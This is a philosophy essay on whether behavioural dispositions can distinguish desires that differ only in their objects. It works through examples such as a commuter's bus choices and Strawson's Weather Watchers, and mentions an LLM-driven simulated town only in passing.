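# Whether behavioural tests can tell apart desires that differ only in what they are for

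## Desires, their objects and the dispositions that go with them

A desire is the state of mind a person is in when she wants something, such as a drink of water or news of an old friend. People often explain one another's actions by desires, which they mostly infer from what others do. Economists use this kind of inference systematically in the theory of revealed preference. As *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Holton, 2009) describes the theory, an agent's actions reveal her preferences.

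Inferring desires from behaviour works well enough for finding out that somebody wants something, but it is less reliable for finding out exactly what they want. A man who waters his neighbour's garden every evening in August may want the plants to survive, or he may want the neighbour to think well of him, and on most evenings the watering looks the same either way. Whether a clever enough test of behaviour can always separate two such desires depends partly on what a desire is. Many philosophers hold that to desire something just is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about, which makes the question especially difficult for them.

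### Type and object

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) lists the usual signs of a desire, using the example of Nora, who wants tea. Nora will typically make herself a cup, or at least feel the urge to. She finds the thought of tea pleasant and her lack of it unpleasant, and her mind keeps coming back to tea.

We can ask what makes Nora's state a desire rather than a belief or a hope, and what makes it a desire for tea rather than for coffee or for ten minutes away from her desk. The first question is about its attitude type, or the kind of mental state it is. The second is about its object, or content, which is what the desire is for. Type and object vary independently. Nora can believe that it will rain, fear that it will rain and want it to rain, which are three types of attitude with one object. If she wants rain and also wants tea, she has two desires with different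 objects.

Everyday words blur the distinction between a mental state and its object. The philosopher Curtis Brown points out that "belief" sometimes means what a person believes and sometimes the state of believing it. When we say Brown's belief that it is sunny outside is true, we mean what he believes, but when we say the belief led him to leave his coat at home, we mean his believing it. "Desire" is ambiguous in the same way. In "her dearest desire has come true", it refers to what she desired, and in "a desire kept her awake", it refers to her state of desiring.

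Philosophers usually describe the object of a desire as a state of affairs, expressed by a "that" clause such as "that it rains" or "that Nora drinks some tea". The letter *p* commonly stands for any such state of affairs. The object determines what would satisfy the desire. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a desire is satisfied if the world comes to be the way the subject wants it to be, just as a belief is true if the world is the way she believes it to be.

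Not everyone accepts that desires are for states of affairs. People say that they want tea, and seldom that they want it to be the case that they have some, and it may seem odd to credit an owl with a desire about a state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reply that seems right as far as it goes. Nora, who wants tea, might have a cup without drinking it or might drink one, either soon or only someday. There is presumably a fact about which of these four outcomes would give her what she wants, and likewise about whether the owl wants to eat the vole or merely to have it. To state such a fact is to name a state of affairs. The object of a desire can also be more exact than the words used to express it. If somebody hands Nora tea that is stale or has arsenic in it, she may well protest that she did not want *that*, although "tea" was the only word she used.

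### Final and instrumental desires

People want some things for their own sake and others as a means to something else. Desires of the first kind are final (many authors say "intrinsic"), and those of the second are instrumental. A desire can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake, and also because he would lose sleep if the child were doing badly.

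On a fairly uncontroversial account, a person forms an instrumental desire for *p* when she already wants *q* and comes to believe that *p* would make *q* more likely. If she is rational, she wants *p* more strongly the more she wants *q* and the more useful she takes *p* to be. Her desire for *p* therefore depends on that belief and should lapse when the belief does. Suppose the man with the watering can wants the plants to survive only because he expects the neighbour to be grateful. Once he learns that the neighbour will never know who watered them, he has no reason left to want them to survive.

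There is also an in-between case, which philosophers call a realizer desire. Someone who wants to be civil and tolerant may want, tonight, not to shout at the drunk under her window. Keeping quiet is an instance of being civil, not really a means to it.

An action, then, can result from a series of wants, of which only the last is apparent from the action. Michael Smith, the philosopher most closely associated with the modern form of the action-based theory, explains actions by pairing a final desire with a belief about means to ends. He still holds this view in Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*. Inferring the desire from the action therefore requires identifying the belief correctly too.

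### The action-based theory

"The primitive sign of wanting," Elizabeth Anscombe wrote, "is trying to get." As a theory of desire this would be too crude, because people want plenty of things that they are not trying to get. Janet craves a yellow mango, there are none in the house, and she cannot face going to the shop. She still wants one. The natural repair is to speak of dispositions. A disposition is a readiness to act in a certain way if certain circumstances arise, whether or not they ever do. It resembles the fragility of a glass: a glass that lands on foam stays whole, and it was fragile all the same. Janet is disposed to get a mango and would get one if it were less trouble. That yields the simple form of the action-based theory:

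To desire that *p* is to be disposed to act so as to bring *p* about.

This lets in too much. A woman with a stutter is disposed to act in a way that brings it about that she stutters, and nobody would conclude that she wants to. So most defenders of the theory bring in the subject's beliefs:

To desire that *p* is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring *p* about.

Smith has argued for a view of this kind since *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). On this view, if Janet wants a mango, she must be ready to go to the fridge if she thinks there is one in it, to ask a friend if she thinks the friend has one, and to do whatever else she might come to believe would get her one. These actions are united only by her belief that each leads to the same result. The view excludes the woman with the stutter, since her stuttering does not come from a belief that it will bring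 anything about.

Smith also used dispositions to say how desires differ from beliefs, in a passage that Bromwich (2009) quotes in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*. Roughly, a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the subject perceives that *p* is false, whereas a desire that *p* tends to persist and disposes her to make *p* true. On seeing that a window is open, someone who believed it was shut gives up the belief, while someone who wants it shut gets up and shuts it. This explains well how the two types of state differ, but it takes their object for granted, since *p* is the same in both. The only part of Smith's formula that could help distinguish desires by their objects is the phrase about making *p* true, which again concerns what the subject is disposed to do.

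Pineda-Oliva (2021), in *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, also uses dispositions to explain several apparently troublesome cases. A sleeping person keeps her desires but does not act on them, because the circumstances that would trigger action are missing. A person may not act on one desire because a stronger one prevents it. Someone can also want the temperature to drop, which nobody can arrange, as long as she would try to arrange it if she came to believe she could. Pineda-Oliva also thinks "belief" is too narrow, because perceptions and memories can guide action just as well. On his version, only the states that bear on how to get the desired thing have to be accurate, so Janet's errors about astronomy do not matter to her search for mangoes.

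### Stalnaker's pair of definitions

The most quoted version of the theory is Robert Stalnaker's, from his 1984 book *Inquiry*. Stanley, in *"Assertion" and Intentionality*, reproduces the passage, in which Stalnaker defines desire and belief together. In slightly different words:

A desire that *p* is a disposition to do things that would tend to make *p* true if all one's beliefs were correct.

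A belief that *p* is a disposition to do things that would tend to get one what one wants if *p* and the rest of one's beliefs were correct.

Each definition mentions the state that the other defines. Suppose Nora opens the left-hand cupboard. A desire for tea would dispose her to do this if she believed the tea was there. By the second definition, she has that belief if she is disposed to act in ways that would satisfy her desires supposing the tea were there. We can't check this without already knowing what she desires. She would have opened the same cupboard if she had wanted coffee and thought the coffee was there.

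Stalnaker recognised this, calling belief and desire "correlative dispositional states". The definitions are meant to apply to a whole set of beliefs and desires at once. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) write in *AI Wellbeing* that one has to check whether a subject's "total set of behavioral dispositions" is that of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Defining the two together is legitimate, but a single action then fits many combinations of belief and desire. Narrowing them down takes further actions or independent evidence about the beliefs.

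Stalnaker does give an independent way to determine what a subject believes. He adds that a belief that *p* is a state that, under optimal conditions, a subject is in only if *p*, and because of *p* or something that entails *p*. Tree rings indicate a tree's age in much the same way. A belief is therefore tied to the world both by what causes it and by what it leads the subject to do. The definition of desire includes only the second kind of tie, since what a desire is for depends on where the subject's actions would lead if her beliefs were true.

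### Behaviour, dispositions and functional role

A theory of desire, or a test for one, may draw on what a subject actually does, on what she is disposed to do, or on the functional role of her state. A state's functional role consists of its typical causes and its typical effects on behaviour and other inner states. These three are easy to confuse, and the example of Janet's mango shows why they should be kept separate.

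Janet and Karl each spend the evening on the sofa, and neither eats or mentions a mango. If there had been a mango in the fridge, Janet would have eaten it at once and Karl would have left it there. So their dispositions differ even though their behaviour that evening was the same. Somebody who only watched them could not have known this, but a tester who put a mango in each fridge would find out quickly.

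Another character, Lena, has every disposition to act that Janet has. Whenever Janet would go and get a mango, Lena would too, by the same route and with the same persistence. But Janet's thoughts drift towards mangoes, the prospect of one cheers her up, and the empty fridge slightly disappoints her. Lena has none of these reactions, and she doesn't enjoy the mangoes she gets. Their states lead to the same actions but have different functional roles. Lena resembles a character whom Holton discusses and attributes to the philosopher Quinn, a man who switches on every radio he can find but takes no pleasure or satisfaction in doing so. Holton reports that people hesitate to say that such a man *wants* the radios on.

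Talking is a kind of acting, so if Lena is to match Janet in all her dispositions to act, she must also be disposed to say, when asked, that she has been looking forward to a mango all day. Most actual people who differ inwardly as much as Janet and Lena do would reveal the difference somewhere, if only in conversation. The case shows that a desire is distinct in principle from the dispositions that go with it, but leaves open how often one occurs without the other.

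Philosophers use both "functional role" and "disposition" in narrower and wider senses. According to Holton, a functional role in Smith's sense is a bundle of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs, and in that narrow sense Janet and Lena have states with the same role. The functionalist theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia use the wider sense, in which a desire is an inner state that plays enough of the causal roles people associate with wanting, including effects on pleasure and attention. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini use "disposition" widely too, to include dispositions to enter other mental states and have conscious experiences as well as to behave. The claim that desires are "nothing but dispositions" can therefore mean different things, depending on whether Lena's missing pleasure counts as a missing disposition.

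### Interpretationism

Interpretationists, of whom Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett are the best known, begin with interpretations rather than inner states. An interpretation assigns beliefs and desires to a subject, and it fits when the subject always behaves as those beliefs and desires would make reasonable. On this view, a subject has beliefs and desires if such an interpretation makes sense of its behaviour, including any speech. Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour one can predict well by treating it as a rational agent "is in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Davidson held that whatever a fully informed interpreter could learn about what a speaker means or believes "is all there is to learn". The interpreter has to follow some general principles, for instance that a creature by and large takes the means to its ends. To exclude thermometers, Dennett added that talk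 of beliefs and desires must explain the thing better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give an example in which the interpreter could check the attributed desire against a written description. In 2023, Park and colleagues built a simulated town, Smallville, whose inhabitants run on a large language model. One inhabitant's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character invited everybody in town and asked what activities they would like. An observer who had never seen the description would find it hard to make sense of these conversations without supposing that the character wanted a party.

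On the interpretationist view, desires belong to the whole creature, and we can identify them without looking inside it. A drawback is that if two interpretations fit everything a subject does and would do, and no principle of interpretation favours either, a strict interpretationist has to say there is no further fact about which of the two desires the subject has.

### A widely held and disputed view

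Pineda-Oliva calls the action-based theory the "default position" among philosophers. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, call it the main dogma about desire. They observe that philosophers have rarely defended it in detail, although theories of action and decision-making in both philosophy and economics rest on it. Its popularity is therefore weaker evidence for it than one might suppose.

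Its rivals start from other items on the list of Nora's symptoms. On pleasure-based theories, to desire that *p* is to tend to be pleased when *p* seems to be the case and displeased when it seems not to be. On value-based theories, it is to see *p* in a favourable light. McCormack (2023) compares two current versions. One identifies a desire to do something with a belief that one has a reason to do it, and the other likens desire to a perception in which the act appears good. On Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory, to desire that *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process that he locates in the brain's dopamine system.

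Some critics of the action-based theory describe people who are disposed to bring a thing about without wanting it. Others object that people can want a thing without being disposed to act, as *Whimsical Desires* argues. Smith himself has moved some way from the purely behavioural picture. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* treats a final desire as made up partly of dispositions to feel, as well as dispositions to act. Smith thinks coherence requires the two to go together, so that someone who is pleased by the thought of *p* for its own sake is also ready to act when she believes that acting will bring *p* about. By that standard, it is doubtful that Lena has a final desire for the mango, even though she would fetch it every time.

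## The objection: different desires that call for the same actions

Maya takes the 8.10 bus every weekday, and it gets her to work on time. She may want to be on time, or she may want to sit near a man who always catches that bus. The bus is so small that every seat is near him. Somebody watching the stop would see the same thing in either case.

If to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about, cases like Maya's look like trouble. To set out the objection we need one piece of shorthand. A desire "calls for" an action, given certain beliefs, when somebody with those beliefs, and with no other desire that bears on the matter, would be disposed to do it. The argument then runs:

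1. Desires with different objects are different desires.
2. Some desires with different objects call for the same actions.
3. On an action-based account, the actions that a desire calls for settle which desire it is.
4. So on an action-based account, some pairs of different desires are a single desire.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. If Maya walks into the office at nine while the passenger is at home in bed, a desire to be on time is satisfied and a desire to sit near him is not. Premise 3 is true only of accounts meant to be complete, since someone can hold that every desire comes with such a disposition without holding that the disposition determines what the desire is for. Most of the dispute is about premise 2, particularly how much "the same actions" has to cover.

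### Four readings of "the same actions"

The phrase can mean at least four things, each more demanding than the one before:

- The two desires call for the same action on some one occasion.
- They call for the same actions in every situation that the subject actually meets.
- They call for the same actions in every situation she could meet, as long as her beliefs about what leads to what stay as they are.
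- They call for the same actions whatever she believed.

Nobody disputes that two desires can call for the same action on one occasion, as Maya's do this morning. Almost anything a person does could serve more than one end.

Two desires can also call for the same actions in every situation a person actually meets. Suppose Maya keeps her job for six years, the passenger never changes his bus, the bus always runs, and then both retire. Nothing she did at the bus stop in those years would be evidence for one desire over the other. This would refute a theory that identified desires with actual behaviour, but the action-based theory is about dispositions. Maya's behaviour during a single drivers' strike might have shown that her dispositions were not what someone had supposed.

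The reading that holds her beliefs fixed is harder to judge, because those beliefs already include views about what would happen if things went differently. Maya knows that if the 8.10 broke down, a taxi would get her to the office by nine, but the passenger would not be in it. Her desire to be on time would then call for taking the taxi, while a desire to be near him would call for waiting at the stop, even though her general beliefs about what leads to what had not changed. To make the actions match in every situation, we would have to give her an odder belief, such as that she arrives on time if and only if she has sat near him. People do sometimes believe that two results always go together. A business owner, for example, may be certain that whatever is good for the firm is good for her family. So this reading is true of some possible subjects and some pairs of desires, but how many real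 cases it covers is open to dispute.

The strongest reading is the most disputed, and it seems false for most pairs of desires. Suppose the subject is able to believe that *p* might come about without *q*. If she believes that pressing a button will bring about *p* and do nothing for *q*, only the desire for *p* calls for pressing it. This argument does not cover pairs such as water and H2O, where neither can exist without the other, or desires that call for no action whatever the subject believes, if there are any.

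### The reply from varying beliefs

Defenders of the action-based theory can therefore accept that Maya's two desires call for the same actions throughout her life and still deny that the theory makes them one desire. The theory identifies a desire with a pattern of dispositions, including what she would do if she had different beliefs, so the objection works only if the two desires match across the whole pattern.

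Stalnaker's definition of desire, in the wording that Stanley quotes, already has this feature, because it refers to a person's beliefs "whatever they are". A disposition covers circumstances that have not arisen, such as Maya's having changed her mind about the bus, so those three words do not refer only to the beliefs she has now. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, make the point explicit. On their formulation, somebody who desires that *p* is disposed, for any type of act, to perform it when she takes it to be conducive to *p*.

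The table shows what each of Maya's desires calls for as her beliefs change. Anything a row does not mention is the same as in the first row.

| What Maya believes | If she wants to reach work on time | If she wants to sit near the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| The 8.10 arrives on time, and he is on it | Take the 8.10 | Take the 8.10 |
| He has switched to the 8.40, which arrives late | Take the 8.10 | Take the 8.40 |
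| Roadworks have made the 8.10 late, and only the 7.50 arrives on time | Take the 7.50 | Take the 8.10 |
| Roadworks have made the 8.10 late, and he has switched to the 7.50 too | Take the 7.50 | Take the 7.50 |
| He is away on holiday | Take the 8.10 | Take no bus |
| The office is shut today | Take no bus | Take the 8.10 |

Four of the six rows are separating cases, where the two desires call for different actions. The row in which everything moves to the 7.50 shows that changing a subject's beliefs doesn't help tell the desires apart unless the two results then require different actions.

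The left-hand column must list beliefs rather than facts, because Maya acts on what she believes. If the passenger has switched to the 8.40 and Maya has not heard, she will take the 8.10 whichever desire she has, and she will be disappointed if she wanted his company. A tester who wants to use the switch has to make sure that she hears about it and believes it.

Milligan would object to the reply by denying that Maya's present dispositions include what she would do after a change of mind. Milligan points out that Gandhi would have tried to commit mass murder if he had come to believe that it was desirable and that the moment was right, yet nobody concludes that he was disposed to mass murder. Milligan therefore denies that an existing disposition can be triggered by a change in the subject's beliefs about which outcomes are desirable or about which acts would bring about a desired outcome.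 On this view, a person who would act if she came to think it would help has only a disposition to acquire a disposition. If that is right, the lower rows of the table describe dispositions Maya might acquire, and her present dispositions are the same whichever of the two desires she has.

The Gandhi example supports the ban on changes in what a person finds desirable, but gives little support to the ban on changed beliefs about means. Suppose Maya reads at the stop that the 8.10 is cancelled and walks round the corner to the tram. It would be strange to say that she was not disposed to do so until she read the notice. The line is also hard to draw, since Milligan allows that an operagoer's disposition to applaud is triggered when she realises that the opera is over, and that is a change of belief too. Milligan's own reason for the restriction concerns character. We blame a person who is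 disposed to kill, but think a person who might come to be so disposed is at worst weak. That may well be a good reason to keep the two apart when judging people, but it seems a much weaker reason to leave Maya's disposition to take the tram out of an account of what she wants.

### Explaining away a surprising choice

The table shows what Maya would do given her beliefs. But an observer also has to infer those beliefs, partly from the same behaviour, so the objector has a reply.

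Suppose a colleague tells Maya that the passenger now takes the 8.40. The next morning she takes the 8.40 and gets to work late. The obvious conclusion is that she wanted to sit near him, but someone convinced that she cares about punctuality can answer that she misread the timetable and thought the 8.40 was an express. If she had stayed on the 8.10, someone convinced that she cares about the passenger could have answered that she didn't believe the colleague, or that she was afraid of seeming to follow the passenger.

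That last explanation adds a desire instead of changing a belief. Grant and Phillips-Brown, in *Getting what you want*, call this type of explanation the "other desires hypothesis" and illustrate it with Portia, who wants to buy a Porsche and is disposed to buy one, but doesn't because she also wants not to ruin herself. This type of explanation is not suspect in itself. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, argues that people with conflicting desires have conflicting dispositions to act, as when somebody wants coffee for the taste but also wants to refrain so that she can sleep. If so, a person who acts on one disposition may still have the other.

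The same move can make it unclear what a desire is for, as another of Grant and Phillips-Brown's examples shows. Millie, who is eating a chocolate chip cookie, says that she wants to drink some milk but that the milk in the fridge is spoiled. She could easily get the milk, but she leaves it there. On the other desires hypothesis, she is disposed to drink it but doesn't because she also wants to avoid a sour taste and an upset stomach. Grant and Phillips-Brown reject this. They hold that Millie can want milk without being disposed to drink spoiled milk, and they infer that she has no desire that just any milk would satisfy. Her inaction therefore fits two accounts of what would satisfy her desire.

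It is easy to think of a case that separates the hypotheses. Suppose we give Millie a tablet that she trusts to remove both the sourness and the risk to her stomach. If those were her only reasons for not drinking the milk, she should now drink it. But if she still leaves it, a stubborn defender of the other desires hypothesis can say that she also dislikes lumps.

Whether such rescues can go on forever depends on how much each one requires us to assume. A single one requires little, since people do misread timetables. But a belief introduced to explain one choice should have other effects too. If Maya took the 8.40 because she thought it was an express, she should be surprised to arrive late. She should recommend it to a colleague in a hurry, and she should not take it again tomorrow for the same reason. Anyone who proposes the misreading is committed to these predictions, which a tester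 can check.

There is a further difficulty on Stalnaker's theory, where beliefs track the facts under optimal conditions. If Maya has a false belief about the 8.40, we can fairly ask what went wrong. Perhaps the timetable was smudged. It is easy to accept that this happened once, but hard to accept that something new goes wrong every morning the passenger changes his bus.

Suppose the passenger tosses a coin each evening to choose between the 8.10 and the 8.40, and Maya hears the result. Over the next ten working days, she takes the same bus as him every time. If her choices had nothing to do with his, the chance of ten matches would be one in 2¹⁰, or one in 1,024, whatever pattern her own choices followed. Ten unrelated misreadings are therefore not a plausible explanation of the matches.

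However, a defender of punctuality could explain Maya's choices with a single added belief: she thinks the passenger is an excellent judge of traffic, so whichever bus he picks will arrive on time. Together with a desire to be punctual, this belief explains all ten mornings and would explain a hundred more, so repeating the coin toss wouldn't help. A different kind of case would. Suppose Maya can see on a live map that his bus is stuck behind an accident and that the other one is moving. If she still boards his bus, the defender has to add that she distrusts the map. A tester can then find out whether she relies on the same map when she is meeting her sister for lunch. Punctuality therefore becomes harder to defend mainly when the cases differ from one another, because each new kind of case requires a new belief, and each new belief should show up elsewhere in what Maya says and does.

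Adding further desires to explain someone's behaviour runs into a similar difficulty. It is believable that Maya was too embarrassed to follow the passenger on one morning. But suppose somebody insists that she wants to be on time, and that on each of the ten mornings some passing desire also led her to take the passenger's bus. A single desire to be on his bus would explain all ten choices. The explanation then attributes to her more or less the desire it was supposed to make unnecessary.

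The everyday cases show that varied tests tend to distinguish between the rival accounts of Maya's desires that a friend of hers might seriously propose. They don't prove that tests can rule out every rival. An interpreter who may change all of Maya's beliefs and desires together has far more freedom than one who changes them one at a time, and David Lewis proved that some of these wholesale changes fit behaviour just as well.

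The rejoinder is also a stronger objection to tests than to theories. If something besides dispositions to act settles what Maya believes, then every row of the table is still correct. Her two possible desires are different dispositions, even if nobody ever finds out which one she has. The rejoinder threatens the action-based theory itself only if beliefs, too, consist wholly in dispositions to act. In that case, two different pairings of a desire with a set of beliefs might yield exactly the same dispositions, and nothing would distinguish them. Stalnaker's view is partly protected, because he holds that a belief, such as trust in the passenger's judgement of traffic, also depends on what caused it.

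### Desires that call for no action

Changing Maya's beliefs separates her two possible desires because she has something to do under each set of beliefs. Some desires seem to call for no action, whatever the person believes. These would be ideal examples for the objector, since any two of them would call for the same behaviour.

The best-known example is Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, an imagined race of creatures rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions and beliefs and, according to Strawson, desires about the weather. But they are by nature incapable of any behaviour. They cannot even perform mental acts, such as deliberately picturing something, although thoughts and images come to them. They do not believe they can affect the weather.

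Döring and Eker imagine one of these creatures, Wendy, who longs for a snow shower and is averse to rain. We can add a neighbour, Walt, who longs for rain and is averse to snow. Neither ever does anything, but Strawson can easily tell them apart because he holds a pleasure-based theory of desire, and snow pleases Wendy and displeases Walt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the creatures Strawson has in mind might include actual people whose neurological injuries have removed their dispositions to act.

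Timothy Schroeder's examples involve people who can act but want something that action seems unsuited to bring about. Someone might want pi to be a rational number (a ratio of two whole numbers), or might want a committee to decide in her favour whatever she does. In Döring and Eker's version of the first example, an ancient Greek mathematician, whom they call Pythagoras, does not know whether pi is rational and badly wants it to be irrational. A rival who wanted it to be rational could do just as little about it.

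Some defenders of the action-based theory reply that these are mere wishes, and that the theory was never about wishes. Döring and Eker offer a principled way to distinguish wishes from desires. They hold that a person can desire that *p* only if there is at least one type of act that she does not rule out as a way of helping to bring *p* about. Janet, who had no mangoes in the house, could meet this weak condition even if she had no idea where to find one. But the Weather Watchers and Pythagoras are sure that nothing they could do would help, so Döring and Eker class them as wishing.

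Ordinary speech does not fit this line very well. Milligan points out that bereaved people want the dead person back even though they see that nothing can be done, and their desire is not idle. He calls such desires helpless and distinguishes them from whimsical desires, which are also helpless but matter neither in themselves nor to how the person's life goes. Even a whimsical desire can acquire what he calls "borrowed seriousness". In his example, a man's best friend has worked for years on a theory about a strange substance on a distant planet. The man wants his friend to be right, so once he understands the theory, he wants the substance to be what the theory says it is, which he would not otherwise care about at all.

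A defender could accept all this and say that "desire" has a narrower, technical sense here. But wishes have objects too, which is a more serious difficulty. Wendy's wish for snow differs from Walt's wish for rain, and calling them both wishes does not explain the difference. If something other than dispositions to act makes hers a wish for snow, the same thing might make Maya's desire a desire for punctuality.

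Döring and Eker avoid this difficulty because they think that wishes involve dispositions to act, just as desires do. *Are there passive desires?* (Wall 2009) defends the link between desire and action in a similar way. Wall considers what he calls "self-passive" desires, such as wanting a committee to choose you without your needing to do anything, or wanting your child to pass her exams on her own. These look absurd if every desire disposes a person to act, since acting would prevent what she wants. Wall argues that they stop being counterexamples once we examine exactly what such a person wants, when we would say that she wants it, and what the theory claims.

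Döring and Eker's treatment of the committee shows how this can work. Someone who wants a decision without any interference from her will refrain from whatever she regards as interfering. If she learned that a well-connected uncle was about to make phone calls on her behalf, she would ask him not to. Similarly, a mother who wants her daughter to pass her exams and a mother who wants her daughter to pass them on her own may behave identically through months of ordinary revision. If someone offered each mother a leaked exam paper, the first would have a reason to take it that the second lacks. Self-passive desires therefore call for plenty of action and restraint, and a tester could separate them much as he would separate Maya's.

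The pi case depends entirely on beliefs that the subject would be foolish to hold. Döring and Eker ask whether Pythagoras would act if he came to think that some act of his would help to make pi irrational, and they see no reason to doubt that he would. If he became convinced that a god settles such questions and listens to petitions, presumably he would pray for one answer and his rival for the other. Milligan's restriction on changed beliefs was designed for this kind of case, and it has more force here than it did with Maya and the tram. Maya could easily learn that the tram is running, but it is much less clear that Pythagoras could come to think of pi as open to influence and still be thinking about the same number.

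The Weather Watchers are the hardest case, because Wendy cannot act and has no belief that acting would help. Döring and Eker nevertheless credit her with a disposition. If she thought that picturing a snow shower would help bring one about, and could make herself picture things, she would picture snow and not rain. Under the same conditions, Walt would picture rain and not snow. But these conditions are impossible, given what Weather Watchers are. On the standard theory of conditionals, developed by David Lewis and Stalnaker, any "if" statement with an impossible condition is automatically true. It would then be just as true that Wendy would picture rain, so she and Walt would not differ in their dispositions. Döring and Eker reject that part of the standard theory, so their defence depends on a disputed point of logic.

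Strawson also objects, and Milligan agrees, that the conditions that trigger a thing's disposition cannot include turning that thing into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the chemicals that make up an operagoer's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would applaud if somebody first assembled it into an operagoer. Milligan allows that a paralysed person has dispositions her body cannot carry out. So whether Wendy has such dispositions depends largely on whether she is more like the paralysed person or the heap. She has beliefs and feelings, which supports the comparison with the paralysed person. But our only reason for saying she would picture snow is that we already know she longs for it. We could not infer what she wants from what she would do, because no one will ever be able to put her in a position to do anything.

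## Necessary conditions and full analyses of desire

The Weather Watchers pose a problem for the view that every desire comes with a disposition to act. Maya, at her bus stop, is consistent with that view because she clearly has dispositions to act, but they might not settle what she wants. The two examples bear on different claims, although philosophers often express both in much the same words.

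Let S be a subject, *p* a state of affairs, and N(*p*) a condition that mentions *p*, such as being disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring *p* about. Somebody might claim that N(*p*) is a necessary condition:

S desires *p* only if S meets N(*p*).

Or she might offer it as a full analysis:

S desires *p* if and only if S meets N(*p*), and that is what desiring *p* consists in.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the action-based theory as a full analysis, an account of what it *is* for an organism to desire something. Stalnaker's definition is also a full analysis. Someone who says only that wanting tea involves being ready to get some is making a much weaker claim.

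### What a counterexample refutes

Tom's cat sleeps on top of the dishwasher. Tom believes that running the machine always wakes her and nothing else ever does. After dinner he wants the dishwasher to run, and he doesn't care whether the cat wakes.

Suppose N concerns only what Tom is disposed to do given the beliefs he has now. He is disposed to do whatever he believes will run the dishwasher. As far as he knows, those are exactly the actions that will wake the cat, so he is also disposed to do whatever he believes will wake her. If *p* is the machine's running and *q* is the cat's waking, Tom meets both N(*p*) and N(*q*) but desires only *p*. The case against the full analysis is then short:

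1. Tom meets N(*q*).
2. If the full analysis is true, everyone who meets N(*q*) desires *q*.
3. So if the full analysis is true, Tom desires *q*.
4. Tom does not desire *q*.
5. So the full analysis is false.

None of this refutes the claim that N is a necessary condition. That claim implies that Tom, who desires *p*, meets N(*p*), and he does. It also implies that anyone who desires *q* meets N(*q*), but someone who doesn't desire *q*, like Tom, can still meet N(*q*) for some other reason. Similarly, if a medical school requires all its graduates to pass anatomy, a vet who has passed anatomy is not an exception to the rule. A counterexample would be somebody who desires *p* without meeting N(*p*), as Strawson thought the Weather Watchers did.

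The reply from varying beliefs works for Tom as it did for Maya. If he came to think that a handclap would wake the cat, he still wouldn't clap, so he doesn't meet a version of N(*q*) that covers changed beliefs.

A defender of the full analysis could also insist that the subject does desire *q*. That is implausible for Tom but correct in some similar cases. If Maya thinks that sitting near the passenger gets her to work on time, she wants to sit near him as a means. So a good counterexample needs a result that the subject neither wants for its own sake nor regards as useful. Side effects like the cat's waking are the best candidates.

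### When a biconditional is true but explains nothing

Suppose somebody improves N until no counterexample is left, even an imaginary one. Then, necessarily, someone desires *p* if and only if they meet N(*p*). The full analysis also claims that desiring *p* *consists in* meeting N(*p*), and this could still be false.

The philosopher Kit Fine gave the standard example of this gap in "Essence and Modality" (1994). If Socrates exists, he must belong to the set whose only member is Socrates. But belonging to that set is no part of what Socrates is, and somebody could understand what he is without having heard of sets. The set, however, is the set it is because Socrates is its member. So although neither can exist without the other, only the set depends on the other for its nature.

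Perhaps nobody could want a mango without having the right dispositions, or have those dispositions without wanting a mango, and perhaps the desire still produces the dispositions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Carolyn Morillo argues along these lines that desires must be distinct from action because they explain it in a non-trivial way. "Janet went to the fridge because she wanted a mango" does seem more informative than "Janet went to the fridge because she was disposed to". But I doubt that this settles the matter. Many people think fragility is just a disposition, yet "The glass broke because it was fragile" is also informative, since it implies that the blow need not have been hard.

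Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder separate desires from their effects for a different reason. According to Pober's *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (2024), they use the familiar effects of desire only to pick out what they want to study. Doctors first identified measles by its rash and later discovered that it was an infection with a particular virus, which can occur without the rash. Likewise, Arpaly and Schroeder say, desires need not be "constituted by any of their most familiar effects". Pober suspects that they did not need to go this far, because many early functionalists already defined mental states as the *typical* causes of certain behaviour, which allows for a desire that fails to produce it.

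Interpretationism comes in two corresponding strengths, a distinction Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take from William Child. On the constitutive version, having certain beliefs consists in being interpretable as having them. On the weaker version, a creature has certain beliefs if and only if it is interpretable as having them, which leaves open which fact explains the other. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini need only the weaker version, because they want to know whether AI systems have beliefs, not what beliefs are.

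Testers can mostly take the same attitude. If a biconditional held in every possible case, they could find out whether someone desired *p* by checking whether she met N(*p*), whatever desires are.

### Letting something else settle the object

Premise 3 of the objection was that, on an action-based account, the actions a desire calls for determine which desire it is. One well-known view rejects this premise. It holds that a state's functional role makes it a desire, but that something else, explained by a separate theory, makes it a desire for rain or for tea.

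Jerry Fodor's version, from his 1987 book *Psychosemantics*, shows the division clearly. In the passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Fodor lists what a psychological theory must say about some states to count as a theory of beliefs and desires. The states must be "semantically evaluable", meaning they can be true or false, or satisfied or unsatisfied. They must have causal powers. And everyday psychological generalisations, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want, must be largely true of them.

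Philosophers often use boxes to picture the distinction between an attitude's type and its object. A sentence in a person's "belief box" is something she believes, and the same sentence in her "desire box" is something she wants. The boxes stand for functional roles. Moving "it is raining" from one box to the other changes only the attitude type, while replacing it with another sentence in the same box changes only the object.

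An order form works in a similar way. The printed layout makes it an order, and what somebody writes in the blank makes it an order for chairs. An order for chairs and an order for desks may send the same van to the same warehouse, but they are still different orders, and the layout is not meant to distinguish them. On the two-part view, the objection is mistaken because the account of functional role is likewise meant to explain only what makes a state a desire, not what the desire is for.

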